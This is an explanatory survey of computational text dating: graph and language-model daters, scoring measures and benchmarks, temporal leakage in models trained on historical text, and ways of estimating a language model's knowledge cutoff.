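A program sometimes has to connect several expressions to date a text. For example, an article may say that a government adopted a policy in 1995 and approved something else "four years after". The correct date is 1999, but earlier programs tended to choose a year close to 1995. *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019) presents NeuralDater, a program designed for such cases. It uses a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The points are events, time expressions and the document's unknown date, and the links have labels such as "before", "after" and "same".

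Each point has a list of numbers, called a vector, which the program updates from the points linked to it:

new vector = f(Σ (W × neighbour's vector + b))

The sum runs over the neighbours, and f is a simple fixed function. Training sets W and b separately for each kind of link, so a neighbour joined by "before" has a different effect from one joined by "after". Information about 1995 can therefore reach the point for the document's date through "four years after". The program combines that point with a summary of the article's words and grammar, then outputs a probability for each year.

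NeuralDater chose the right year 19 percentage points more often than the best earlier program. But it depends on other software to find the events and label the links, so that software's mistakes can affect the date. The graph adds almost nothing when a text has no events or time expressions.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained language model

Builders now often start from a pre-trained language model instead of designing the clues by hand. A common choice is BERT or one of its relatives, which learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The builder adds one output for each period and fine-tunes the model on dated texts. The model can pick up clues that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to find out which clues it uses.

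An ordinary pre-trained model mixes uses of a word from different centuries. For example, "broadcast" usually referred to sowing seed before the twentieth century and to radio or television afterwards. Time-aware training is meant to preserve such differences. Piryani and colleagues describe several models of this type, including TempoBERT and BiTimeBERT, whose training incorporates dates and time expressions. TempoBERT trains on texts that begin with a marker for their date. When the marker is hidden during training and the model has to fill it in, the model is in effect dating the text.

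In *Time-Aware Language Modeling for Historical Text Dating*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a model called TALM. They trained a separate BERT on each period, which gave every word one vector per period, and then rotated the sets of vectors to make them comparable. The date of a new text is unknown, so TALM cannot look up the vectors for the right period and instead learns to produce suitable ones from the surrounding words.

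TALM is trained to predict the period of a text from a block of 30 sentences. On scientific writing from the Royal Society, divided into eleven 20-year bins from 1660 to 1880, it placed 62.8% of blocks in the right bin and 88.3% within one bin of it. Ren and colleagues split the blocks between training and testing at random, so parts of the same article could appear in both. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising an article's subject or author.

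In *Temporal-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning for Automatic Text Dating*, Wang, Liang and Ren (2025) avoided retraining a whole model by keeping its weights fixed and training a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed in front of the text. They produced the prompt with a second model, which they had trained partly to estimate how many periods separate two texts. Their training also penalised large dating errors more heavily than small ones.

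The best version chose the right bin 63.0% of the time on the same Royal Society collection. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT without special treatment of time, reached 62.3% in the same experiment after ordinary fine-tuning, so the time-aware training made little difference to accuracy on these texts. The best version's practical advantage is that its training adjusted only 3.4% of the model's parameters.

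Each of these fine-tuned models can choose only from its own list of periods. A model with outputs for 1660 to 1880 will still place a 1950 physics paper within that range, perhaps with high confidence.

### Predicting a distribution

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write as people did at particular dates between 1831 and 1930, and needed a dating program to measure whether the style matched. A list of anachronistic words would not have been enough. They compare an 1888 medical textbook, which calls one thing the "real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's answer, which calls it the "primary driver". Both words in the modern phrase existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960.

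Their date predictor takes a passage of up to 256 tokens and assigns a probability to each of 36 ten-year bins, from 1680 to 2040. They fine-tuned it from DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, using passages from 4,325 texts published between 1700 and 2020. They used 2,000 passages from each decade so that the predictor could not do well by favouring decades with more books. They put all of each author's work in either the training set or the test set.

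The predictor's training target is a bell curve centred on the publication year, with a standard deviation of 15 years. For a passage from 1883, the target gives about 26% to the 1880s, 23% to the 1870s, 19% to the 1890s and almost nothing to the 1980s. Training therefore penalizes a near miss much less than a large error. The bins extend 20 years beyond the oldest and newest training texts because cutting off part of the curve would shift the targets for those texts towards the middle.

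On passages from 1831–1930 by authors it had not trained on, the predictor's average error was 16.7 years, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the true date. If a program puts all its probability on one year, the score is the ordinary error in years. For a text from 1880, a program that puts all its probability on 1890 scores 10, while one that splits it equally between 1870 and 1890 scores 5. Spreading probability over several years therefore improves the score when the date is uncertain, but spreading it more widely than necessary around the right date worsens it.

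Underwood and colleagues compared the predicted date of each imitation with the predicted dates of authentic passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. If a model's imitation of writing from 1880 gets a predicted date of 1907, the 27-year difference is hard to interpret alone, because the predictor may also date many real passages from 1880 too late. If 30 of every 100 real passages were dated at least 27 years too late, the 1907 result would be unremarkable.

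This calibration works when someone has proposed a date, as when an archivist tests whether a letter could be from 1880. It cannot be applied directly to a text of completely unknown date, because there would be no way to choose the authentic passages. The predictor also learned from publication dates, so if an author kept a manuscript in a drawer for 30 years, its training label is the year it was printed.

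Labels are a different problem for Google DeepMind's programs for ancient inscriptions, because historians can date most of these texts only to a range of years. Assael, Sommerschild and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and Attributing Ancient Texts Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained Ithaca on Greek inscriptions from 800 BC to AD 800. Its input is the surviving text, with gaps marked. For dating, it outputs a probability for each decade. The training target spreads the probability evenly over the decades in the historians' range. Ithaca's date estimates were about 30 years from the historians' ranges on average. It also suggests missing letters and the region an inscription came from.

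Its successor, Aeneas, does similar work for Latin inscriptions and finds inscriptions with related wording that a historian can check. In *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks* (2025), Assael, Sommerschild and colleagues report that its estimates fall an average of about 13 years from the historians' date ranges. An estimate anywhere inside a historian's range counts as having no error, so this figure is not comparable with the 16.7 years for Chronologic's predictor.

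Aeneas's dating of the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, also shows why a distribution can be more useful than a single date. The probabilities had a smaller peak in the last decade BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, and historians have argued for dates in both periods. Averaging the two peaks would have given a date between them that had less support than either.

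Both programs date an inscription from its text alone, so neither uses letter shapes or the style of the carving. Aeneas can use a photograph to estimate where an inscription came from, but not to estimate its date. Both programs also learn from dates that historians assigned, and *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) warns that a model trained on editors' dates for Greek papyri learns to reproduce the editors' judgement.

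Such a program can avoid some of the mistakes in its labels. Historians had long dated a group of Athenian decrees to before about 446 BC because of the shape of one letter, but later research moved many of them to the 420s. Ithaca's average estimate for the group was 421 BC. Ithaca had no information about the letter's shape, and the wording resembled that of later decrees. A program would have much more difficulty correcting an error that affected most of its training dates.

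### Asking a general model

The easiest option is to ask a general-purpose language model when a text was written. The prompt can list the permitted periods or ask for a probability for each. It can also include a few dated examples, which show the model the required answer format and what texts from each period look like. The model learned about dates only by learning to predict text.

Chambers observed that the article about the museum fund-raiser would be hard to date without very detailed knowledge of the museum. A large general model has a large advantage over the older programs because it may well have learned when the planetarium opened, who ran the museum and what tickets cost, and it can combine such facts without a separate program for each type of clue.

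Wang and colleagues tested three small open models on the Royal Society texts without fine-tuning them. Qwen2-7B chose the right period 20.0% of the time, GLM-4-9B 0.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 0.03%. Random guessing among eleven periods would score about 9%, so the last two models probably scored so low because they failed to answer with one of the permitted labels. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of what they had learned about old texts.

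They are even weaker evidence about the largest current models. When Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write in the style of a given year, their predictor dated the results only four years too late on average. Writing in a period's style is a different task from dating a text, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. Still, a model could hardly do this without learning a lot about how English changed.

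A general model may also have been trained on the text. If its training data included a famous letter and its date, it can give the right date from memory, and the same prompt may work much less well on an unpublished letter.

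## Testing a text dater: benchmarks, scores and common errors

Researchers test a text dater on texts of known date. The result depends partly on how they score errors, since the same answers can look good by one measure and poor by another. It also depends on the "known" dates, which are often editors' estimates.

### Ways to score a date

In this example, which uses invented figures, a program has dated five letters. A historian has already given each letter a range of possible years, and the midpoint of that range is used in place of the true date.

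| Letter | Historian's range | Midpoint | Program's answer | Right century? | Error in years | Distance to range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1782–1798 | 1790 | 1798 | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| B | 1801–1809 | 1805 | 1895 | Yes | 90 | 86 |
| C | 1840–1860 | 1850 | 1858 | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| D | 1898 | 1898 | 1902 | No | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1905–1915 | 1910 | 1890 | No | 20 | 15 |

The simplest score is accuracy by bin, the share of texts that the program puts in the right period. With centuries as the bins, the program scores 60% here. Letter B counts as a success even though the program's date is 90 years off, while letter D counts as a failure for a date only four years off. A program that answered "1800s" every time would also score 60%, because three of the five letters come from that century.

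Macro-F1 is harder on a program that always gives the commonest answer. For each period it combines precision (of the texts the program assigned to the period, the share that belong there) with recall (of the texts that belong there, the share the program found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the periods' F1 scores, so a century with one letter counts as much as a century with three. The program in the table scores 1 for the 1700s, 0.67 for the 1800s and 0 for the 1900s, so its macro-F1 is 0.56. The program that always answers "1800s" scores 0.75 for that century and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.25.

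Measuring the error in years avoids the problem of borders between bins. The mean error is 26 years, but most of that comes from letter B, and without it the mean would be 10. The median error, which one bad miss hardly affects, is 8 years. The distance to the historian's range averages 21 years, which is lower than the mean error because any answer inside the range counts as correct. This is fair when nobody knows the exact year, but it can make a program look more accurate on letters that historians found harder to date.

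A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives its chosen century a probability of 90% each time, it should be right nine times in ten. This one was right three times in five. A perfectly calibrated program would get three or fewer right out of five about one time in twelve, so a researcher needs many more than five letters to show that a program is overconfident.

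### Language models against a word counter

In *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Raihan and Zampieri (2026) tested seven language models on three collections. Colonia contains Portuguese texts from the sixteenth to the early twentieth century, divided into five one-century classes. CLMET contains British English texts from 1710 to 1920, divided into three 70-year periods. DTE contains English texts from 1700 to 2010 and comes from a 2015 competition.

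Three of the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were commercial. The other four (Llama, Gemma 2, Mistral and Nemotron) were small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model dated passages of 10, 50 or 100 tokens. The zero-shot prompt listed the permitted periods and gave the passage. The five-shot prompt also included five dated examples.

The baseline is a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier much older than language models. It turns each passage into a list of weighted word counts and learns boundaries that separate the periods. The table gives macro-F1, with zero-shot before the slash and five-shot after it. Gemma 2 was usually the best of the open models.

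| Collection | Tokens | SVM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonia | 10 | 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Colonia | 50 | 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.38 |
| Colonia | 100 | 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
| CLMET | 10 | 0.70 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
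| CLMET | 50 | 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.26 / 0.39 |
| CLMET | 100 | 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.53 |
| DTE | 10 | 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| DTE | 50 | 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.22 / 0.39 |
| DTE | 100 | 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.52 |

On the shortest passages, of ten tokens, only one of the language models' 42 scores (seven models on three collections with two kinds of prompt) beat the older method, an SVM. That score was GPT-4o's on Colonia, with five examples in the prompt. Ten tokens are seven or eight English words, which is very little to reason about. The SVM trained on each collection, so it could learn which spellings and subjects went with each period, while the language models saw at most five examples. If passages from one novel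 were in both its training and test sets, it may also have learned to recognise particular authors.

The commercial models overtook the SVM on longer passages, and at 100 tokens with five examples, all three matched or beat it on every collection. The open models never beat it by prompting alone. After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 scored 0.73, 0.75 and 0.78 on 100-token passages from the three collections, slightly better than the SVM on two of them and slightly worse on CLMET. Someone with many dated texts and a small budget would lose little accuracy by using the SVM, which relies on word counts.

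Small differences in the table may be unreliable. With five examples, Claude's score on DTE fell from 0.85 at 50 tokens to 0.74 at 100, although the longer passages contained more evidence. The number of periods in DTE is also unclear. Raihan and Zampieri's overview gives about four, but their sample prompt lists sixteen periods of 20 years. A score of 0.72 would be far more impressive with sixteen periods than with four. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) notes that the competition had versions with fine, medium and coarse intervals.

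The bigger limitation is that the models are from 2024. The nearest evidence on newer ones comes from Chronologic, a test of period writing by Underwood and colleagues. When they asked GPT-4o to write in the style of given years, their date predictor placed the results 79 years too late on average. The error was 28 years for GPT-4.1 and under 7 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, while GPT-5.4's writing was placed 2 years too early. When they showed several reasoning models their own poorer answers beside authentic period ones, the models picked the authentic answer between 71% and 84% of the time.

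Dating a text is more like recognising genuine period writing than producing it. Raihan and Zampieri's scores therefore probably understate what current models could do with 50 or 100 tokens. It is harder to guess how much newer models would improve with only ten.

### Where the right answers come from

A score measures how well a model's dates agree with the labels, and for old documents the labels are often someone's judgement. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, a paper on handwritten text recognition (HTR), includes a dating test on 4,681 Greek papyri. When the evidence does not settle a papyrus's date, papyrologists conventionally assign it to a whole century.

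The programs in the study trained on the midpoint of the editor's date range. Suppose one scribe wrote in AD 195 and another in 205, and editors assigned the papyri to the second and third centuries. Two documents written ten years apart would then be labeled a century apart, at about 150 and 250. A program that learns this convention will do well on the test, because the test labels follow it too.

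The best program was off by 55 years on average, compared with 184 years for always answering the median date. It chose the right century for 67.6% of the papyri, whereas always choosing the most common century would have been right for about 29%. Its answer fell inside the editor's range only 19.1% of the time. That figure is so low mainly because editors had dated 43% of the test papyri to an exact year, so an answer even one year off counted as a miss. Those exact dates are the most reliable labels, but many probably come from a dating formula in the text, which a program can also use.

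Project Gutenberg, a library of more than 75,000 free e-books, records the day each e-book went online, but mostly not the year the book first appeared. In *Filling the Temporal Void*, Momen, Schaaf and Mehler (2025) tried to supply a year for 72,103 of the books. They took the earliest known year of publication as the right answer, and checked their methods on 7,168 recent additions for which Gutenberg had recorded that year.

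Without seeing any of a book's text, three small language models named the exact year for only 9% or 10% of these books. Given the first and last 5,000 tokens, Gemma 2 was right for 84%, with a median error of six years on the rest. It did worse with the first 10,000 tokens (65%), because the year is sometimes at the end. The last page of Roy Norton's story "Old Harmless", for example, gives the date of the magazine issue in which the story appeared, December 7, 1920. Counting any answer in the right decade as correct raised the accuracy to 90%, and counting any in the right century raised it to 97%.

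The model was mostly finding printed dates. The year it chose appeared in the supplied pages for 83% of the books, and those answers were right 90% of the time. Looking for a printed date is a sensible way to catalogue a library, but the 84% accuracy is poor evidence of how well the model would date a letter with no year on it. More elaborate instructions for working out the year reduced accuracy to 70%.

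The experiment without text also shows bad calibration. Momen and colleagues told the models not to answer if they were uncertain, but Mistral Nemo gave a year for 99% of the books, and nine in ten of its answers were wrong.

### Recognising a famous book

One of Raihan and Zampieri's sample prompts asks for the period of the opening passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), and gives 1780–1850 as the correct answer. The test is meant to measure whether a model can date a passage from its style, but a model might instead recognise the novel's first sentence, one of the most quoted in English, and give the date from memory.

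The three collections are public, and Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models' pre-training data may have included the texts. This makes the comparison with the SVM less fair, since the SVM learned only from its training passages. It also makes the effect of length harder to interpret. A hundred tokens contain more evidence of period than ten, but they also make a book easier to recognise, and these two effects cannot be separated using the scores.

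Underwood and colleagues tried to measure this problem for their own collection, from which they had excluded well-known authors. They took 60 passages of 100 words from 16 books and removed from each passage a name too obscure to guess. Four models, including GPT-5.4, supplied none of the missing names in 240 attempts. When the researchers then offered the names as multiple-choice answers, models that did better at picking names from a book did no better on the benchmark's other questions about that book.

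This is good evidence that the models had not memorised those books word for word, but it does not rule out a vaguer memory, such as an association between a certain author and the 1870s. The low scores on Gutenberg books when the models were not given the text are further evidence against memorisation, at least for small models and for recent additions to the library, which are probably less famous than Austen's novels. A stricter test of dating would use letters that an archive first transcribed after the model's training data ended.

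### Clues that belong to another date

A program can also read every clue correctly and still date a text to the period it describes instead of the year it was written. For example, the Library of Congress catalogue *Motion pictures, 1940–1949*, a Gutenberg book, appeared in 1953. Historical novels also tend to make a program's estimate too early, while texts that refer to future years can make it too late. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, and found a comic story from 1905 set in 1953 and a loan agreement from 1908 with repayments until 1968. Sorting a program's errors by genre can expose this confusion, since novels about the past will be dated too early and repayment schedules too late.

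A library catalogue may list a reprint under the year it was reissued instead of the year the text was first published. WorldCat, for example, dates Emil Petaja's 1951 story "The Answer" to 2021, the year Project Gutenberg put it online. A new edition may also contain a modern preface or footnotes. Dating the book section by section can reveal these additions, because the preface will seem to come from a later period than the chapters.

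Misdated translations are easier to miss. Kocur took some texts from a Polish online library that files translations under the period of the original work. After training his models, he found that the collection included 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s and 79 other translations still in copyright. A translation's date of composition is when the translator wrote it, whatever the age of the original.

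Transcription errors are most harmful when they change a number. In a nineteenth-century Polish encyclopedia, scanning software misread the year 1289 as 1989. A program that dated a text by the latest year it mentions would place the encyclopedia more than a century too late.

Scattered wrong letters have a smaller effect, which the papyrus study measured by adding errors to clean text. Its programs use short runs of letters. If a share c of the letters is wrong, about (1 − c)ⁿ of the runs of n letters remain intact. With one letter in five wrong, about half of the three-letter runs and a third of the five-letter runs are intact. The best program's mean error rose from 55 years to 97, and its accuracy by century fell from 67.6% to 49.2%.

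The programs kept 90% of their accuracy only if no more than about 3% of letters were wrong. On a set of 373 papyri, a real recogniser had a median error rate of 22%. Its mistakes reduced accuracy less than artificial errors at the same rate, probably because real mistakes come in clusters and leave more of the text intact. The length of the text matters even more. A 500-letter text with a fifth of its letters wrong still has about 250 intact three-letter runs, five times as many as a perfect fragment of 50 letters. On fragments of fewer than 100 letters, the best program's mean error was 80 years even without transcription mistakes.

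Imitations of old writing can fool a program that dates texts. Raihan and Zampieri had the three commercial models write new passages in the style of each period, then asked the open models to date them. The scores were within 0.12 of those on authentic passages. The open models therefore usually treated a new passage in the style of the 1600s much as they would treat a real one.

Underwood and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell authentic historical text from machine-written text. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the intended date but only 23.7 for authenticity. Its writing exaggerates the period, with too many *thees* and *thous* in the dialogue and women who are too pious. But a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 scored 98.9 for date and 88.4 for authenticity, so someone who fine-tuned a model could probably get most imitations past both checks.

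### Training a model on the dated texts

A researcher can also test the dates assigned to texts by training a language model from scratch on only those dated before a certain year. If the model reproduces facts about later events, later text has got into the training set, a fault known as temporal leakage.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest attempt of this kind they knew of. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English intended to date from before 1931. To remove later material, they built an anachronism classifier that classifies documents by their n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words like the shingles used to compare charters. A document with many phrases typical of later decades is suspect, even if it is catalogued as a 1925 text.

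An earlier, smaller version of talkie nevertheless named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 and listed several of his New Deal laws, but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

According to Levine and colleagues, such knowledge commonly enters through modern documents with a wrong date in their records and through old documents with later introductions or footnotes. A classifier that judges whole documents is badly suited to catching the second kind, because a 500-word introduction from 1950 makes up only 0.5% of the text in a 100,000-word novel from 1890. A text can also state new facts without using new phrases. For example, a sentence saying that President Roosevelt signed a banking law in 1933 contains no word that was unfamiliar in 1930.

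The collection is so large that the filter will almost certainly miss some later text. If it missed only one token in a thousand, 260 million tokens of later text would remain, equal to 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each. The software that transcribes old pages can also introduce later information. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription programs based on AI models were more accurate than older ones but sometimes inserted modern facts.

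Kocur used a more elaborate filter for the Polish collection. It excluded any document that contained a word such as "Gestapo" or a publisher's copyright notice. Less reliable signs, such as web addresses or years after 1918, counted only if the document also used enough of the spelling that later became standard. Kocur chose the words by reading examples, and dropped more than he added. He dropped "Stalin", for instance, because it was a surname in the Polish press in 1914. The filter removed all 331 documents that mentioned Hitler, but it missed a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920, which Kocur found by reading. This kind of filter cannot catch a later text that contains no modern words or dates.

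In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with their own TypewriterLM and other models trained on old text. They asked each model about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The table uses their more lenient standard, under which an answer must add correct information that isn't in the question but doesn't have to give the right year.

| Model | Intended cutoff | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events | Later ÷ earlier |
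|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM shows no knowledge of later events, but it shows almost none of earlier ones either. The last column allows for this by dividing one score by the other. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction in similar tests. By this measure, talkie leaks less than TypewriterLM and slightly more than GPT-1900. The later-event scores represent only about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, so different questions could easily change the order of these two models.

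Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misleading dates in library records. For journals and other series, the main date in a record can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1913.

The easier method of telling an ordinary model to forget the later years fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after a given date. Further training on old text does not solve the problem either. Fittschen and colleagues fine-tuned a modern Llama model on books from 1750–1820, and it still completed a sentence with a car-related meaning of "pound". A model trained from scratch on the same books ranked that answer as very unlikely. But it did guess "silver" in the later sense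 of a silver medal, probably because the sentence also mentioned gold, so a correct answer about the future is not always a leak.

Economists often test a trading strategy on old news to see how much money it would have made. If the model they use was trained on text about what happened next, this leakage can make the strategy look better than it was, an error called lookahead bias. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two series of models built to avoid this error, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. The first model in each series was trained on text from before 2000, and each later model was made by training the previous one on another year's text.

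To check for leaks of later information, He and colleagues asked the models to fill in the names of US presidents. The ChronoBERT models were right in 68 of 78 cases before their cutoffs and 1 of 78 after, while the ChronoGPT models were right in 77 before and 4 after. All five correct post-cutoff answers were Donald Trump for 2025, from models that had already learned of his first term and were almost certainly repeating a familiar name. Neither series could complete sentences about major events after its models' cutoffs. For the 2020 pandemic, most of the earlier ChronoBERT models answered "influenza".

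These results are evidence against large leaks, but a test of six presidential inaugurations and six other events is too small to detect small leaks reliably. If a model leaked at talkie's rate of 0.9%, twelve questions about later events would reveal it only about one time in ten. The chance is probably somewhat higher here, because presidents are among the facts most likely to leak.

He and colleagues then used the models to predict the next day's share prices from financial news. The resulting portfolios earned about as much for their risk as those based on Llama 3.1, a larger model whose training data ran to 2023. Llama's knowledge of later events had apparently added little to its results, though they warn that the effect may differ for other models and uses.

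Leaks can also occur after pre-training. Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to grade talkie's answers during post-training, and afterwards the smaller version wrote in modern-style lists. Luo and colleagues guarded against such leaks by limiting each example answer to words from its historical source and a short list of common function words.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that uses GPT-5 nano to remove facts that could become outdated from fine-tuning examples. The filter's instructions classify "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because it will stay true. But React 18, a version of a web software library, came out in 2022, so the sentence would leak later information into any model with an earlier cutoff.

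## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

OpenAI gives July 2024 as the end of the training data for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model it released in August 2025. When asked, the model gave September 2021 as its cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) recorded both dates and then tested the model on questions about the news. Its answers became much worse for news from around September 2023 onward.

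The declared cutoff is the date the developer gives for the newest text in the training data. The effective cutoff, found by testing, depends on how much the model learned from that text, and can differ from one subject to another. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. The model generates this date as it does any other answer, and may have learned it from text about a different model.

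### Asking the developer

Normally only the developer can look at the training data, so the cutoff date it declares is the natural place to start. Anthropic lists one for each of its models, such as January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Pęzik and colleagues found no declared cutoff for several models from DeepSeek and Mistral. For AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, they found March 2024 in one place and August 2024 in another.

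If the developer gives no cutoff date, the release date sets the latest possible one. A model with downloadable weights cannot contain information about events after its release. This limit is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's servers, because the developer can change the model after release. The true cutoff may be much earlier. Mistral released Mistral Large 2512 in December 2025, but on Pęzik and colleagues' live *LLMLagBench* leaderboard its knowledge of the news ends around September 2024.

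A declared date also doesn't show how much text the developer had from the last few months before it. A developer could truthfully declare "July 2024" with only a handful of pages from that month.

### Asking the model

Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs and tested their knowledge, finding at least one clear drop for 34 of them. Of those 34, nineteen gave a date at least six months before their last drop, and eight gave a date two to nine months after it. Self-reports are therefore usually too early, but adding a fixed number of months would make some of them worse.

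Another approach is to ask the model about one fact at a time and have it indicate whether it knows the answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or a company's share price at the end of a month. The aim was to help economists avoid lookahead bias. Most questions offered four possible values. In one version, each value was listed twice, so that the model could either claim to know it or mark it as a guess.

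GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts. But when it had to choose a value for the facts it had said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. For example, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the correct figure of $55.51. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen close to chance.

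Choosing from four values is easier than recalling one, so GPT-5 may have been unable to produce the figure unaided when it answered that it didn't know. Either way, an answer of "I don't know" is weak evidence that the fact is outside a model's training data.

### Comparing dated versions of a page

Researchers can test a model's knowledge without asking it questions. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared old versions of Wikipedia pages to find out which version a model fits best. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected the version of each that was current in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they ran the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and calculated its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

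For each month, they averaged the results after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, because a page that had briefly become a redirect could distort the average. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Suppose a town's page gave its population as 41,200 until 2020 and as 43,900 from then on. If the training data contain six copies of the old page and one of the new, the model is likely to give "41,200" the higher probability, so the old version will have the lower perplexity even though the model has also seen the new one. One page is weak evidence, but the same pattern across thousands of pages gives a fairly smooth curve. The estimates were stable with as few as 100 pages and became erratic with 50.

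The method gave a clear result for three families of models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers deliberately counted three times. Perplexity was lowest for versions of Wikipedia from that month.

RedPajama, a later open model, gave a very different result. Its training data include a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. The data are public, so Cheng and colleagues could search them to find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages they found were versions from before 2023.

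They identified two causes. Most of the training data came from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies huge numbers of web pages and publishes them in batches. A batch collected in 2023 contains whatever was online that year, including copies of Wikipedia articles made in 2016 and never updated. A developer who adds a new batch to make a model more current therefore also adds a lot of old text.

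The other cause is that developers' software for removing repeated pages misses many of them. In C4, a widely used collection made from a single Common Crawl batch, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a document that differed only in spacing, and other copies that differed in little more than their citation numbers. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own website, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb still fitted Wikipedia as it was around January 2020, because it had learned the articles from copies on other sites.

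Removing duplicates more thoroughly would not necessarily make a model more current. Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, has a version trained with the duplicates removed, and that version's best fit is earlier and less sharp. The effective cutoff depends on the balance between old and new versions of a text, and removing duplicates had taken out the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, which left the older copies from the web with more influence.

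Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the perplexity method's estimates with the end of the training data for 13 base models and found an average error of 2.71 years. For one OLMo 2 model, whose data ran to December 2023, the method gave September 2018. The year at which a model switches verb tense was a much better guide, with an average error of 0.85 years.

That is a poor estimate of when the training data ended, but Cheng and colleagues designed the method to find which version of a resource a model knows best. If a model has mostly seen the 2018 versions of a set of pages, 2018 is the useful date for someone relying on it for their contents. They give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with a 2023 cutoff, when most of what it learned about the tax code dates from 2022. The Wikipedia versions they used also stop in April 2023, so the latest date the method could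 have given for those pages is eight months before December 2023.

The method requires the probabilities the model gives to each token, which many commercial developers do not provide. Even when they do, nobody outside the company can check the result against the training data. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says his team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those findings as they could for the open model OLMo.

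### Asking about the news

Testing with questions works on any model that can answer them. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped those about the same story. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. The set, completed in October 2025, covers almost five years.

A usable question is one that nobody could have answered before the event. For example, one usable question asks for the name of the man killed by a gunman at a New York hotel in December 2024. Nobody could have foreseen that the answer would be Brian Thompson, an insurance executive. A question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 was rejected because the holiday falls on May 5 every year.

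The prompt tells the model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares each answer with the correct one and gives it 0 points for no match, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a full match. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human judges. The researchers count refusals separately because a model that declines to answer may still have learned about the event.

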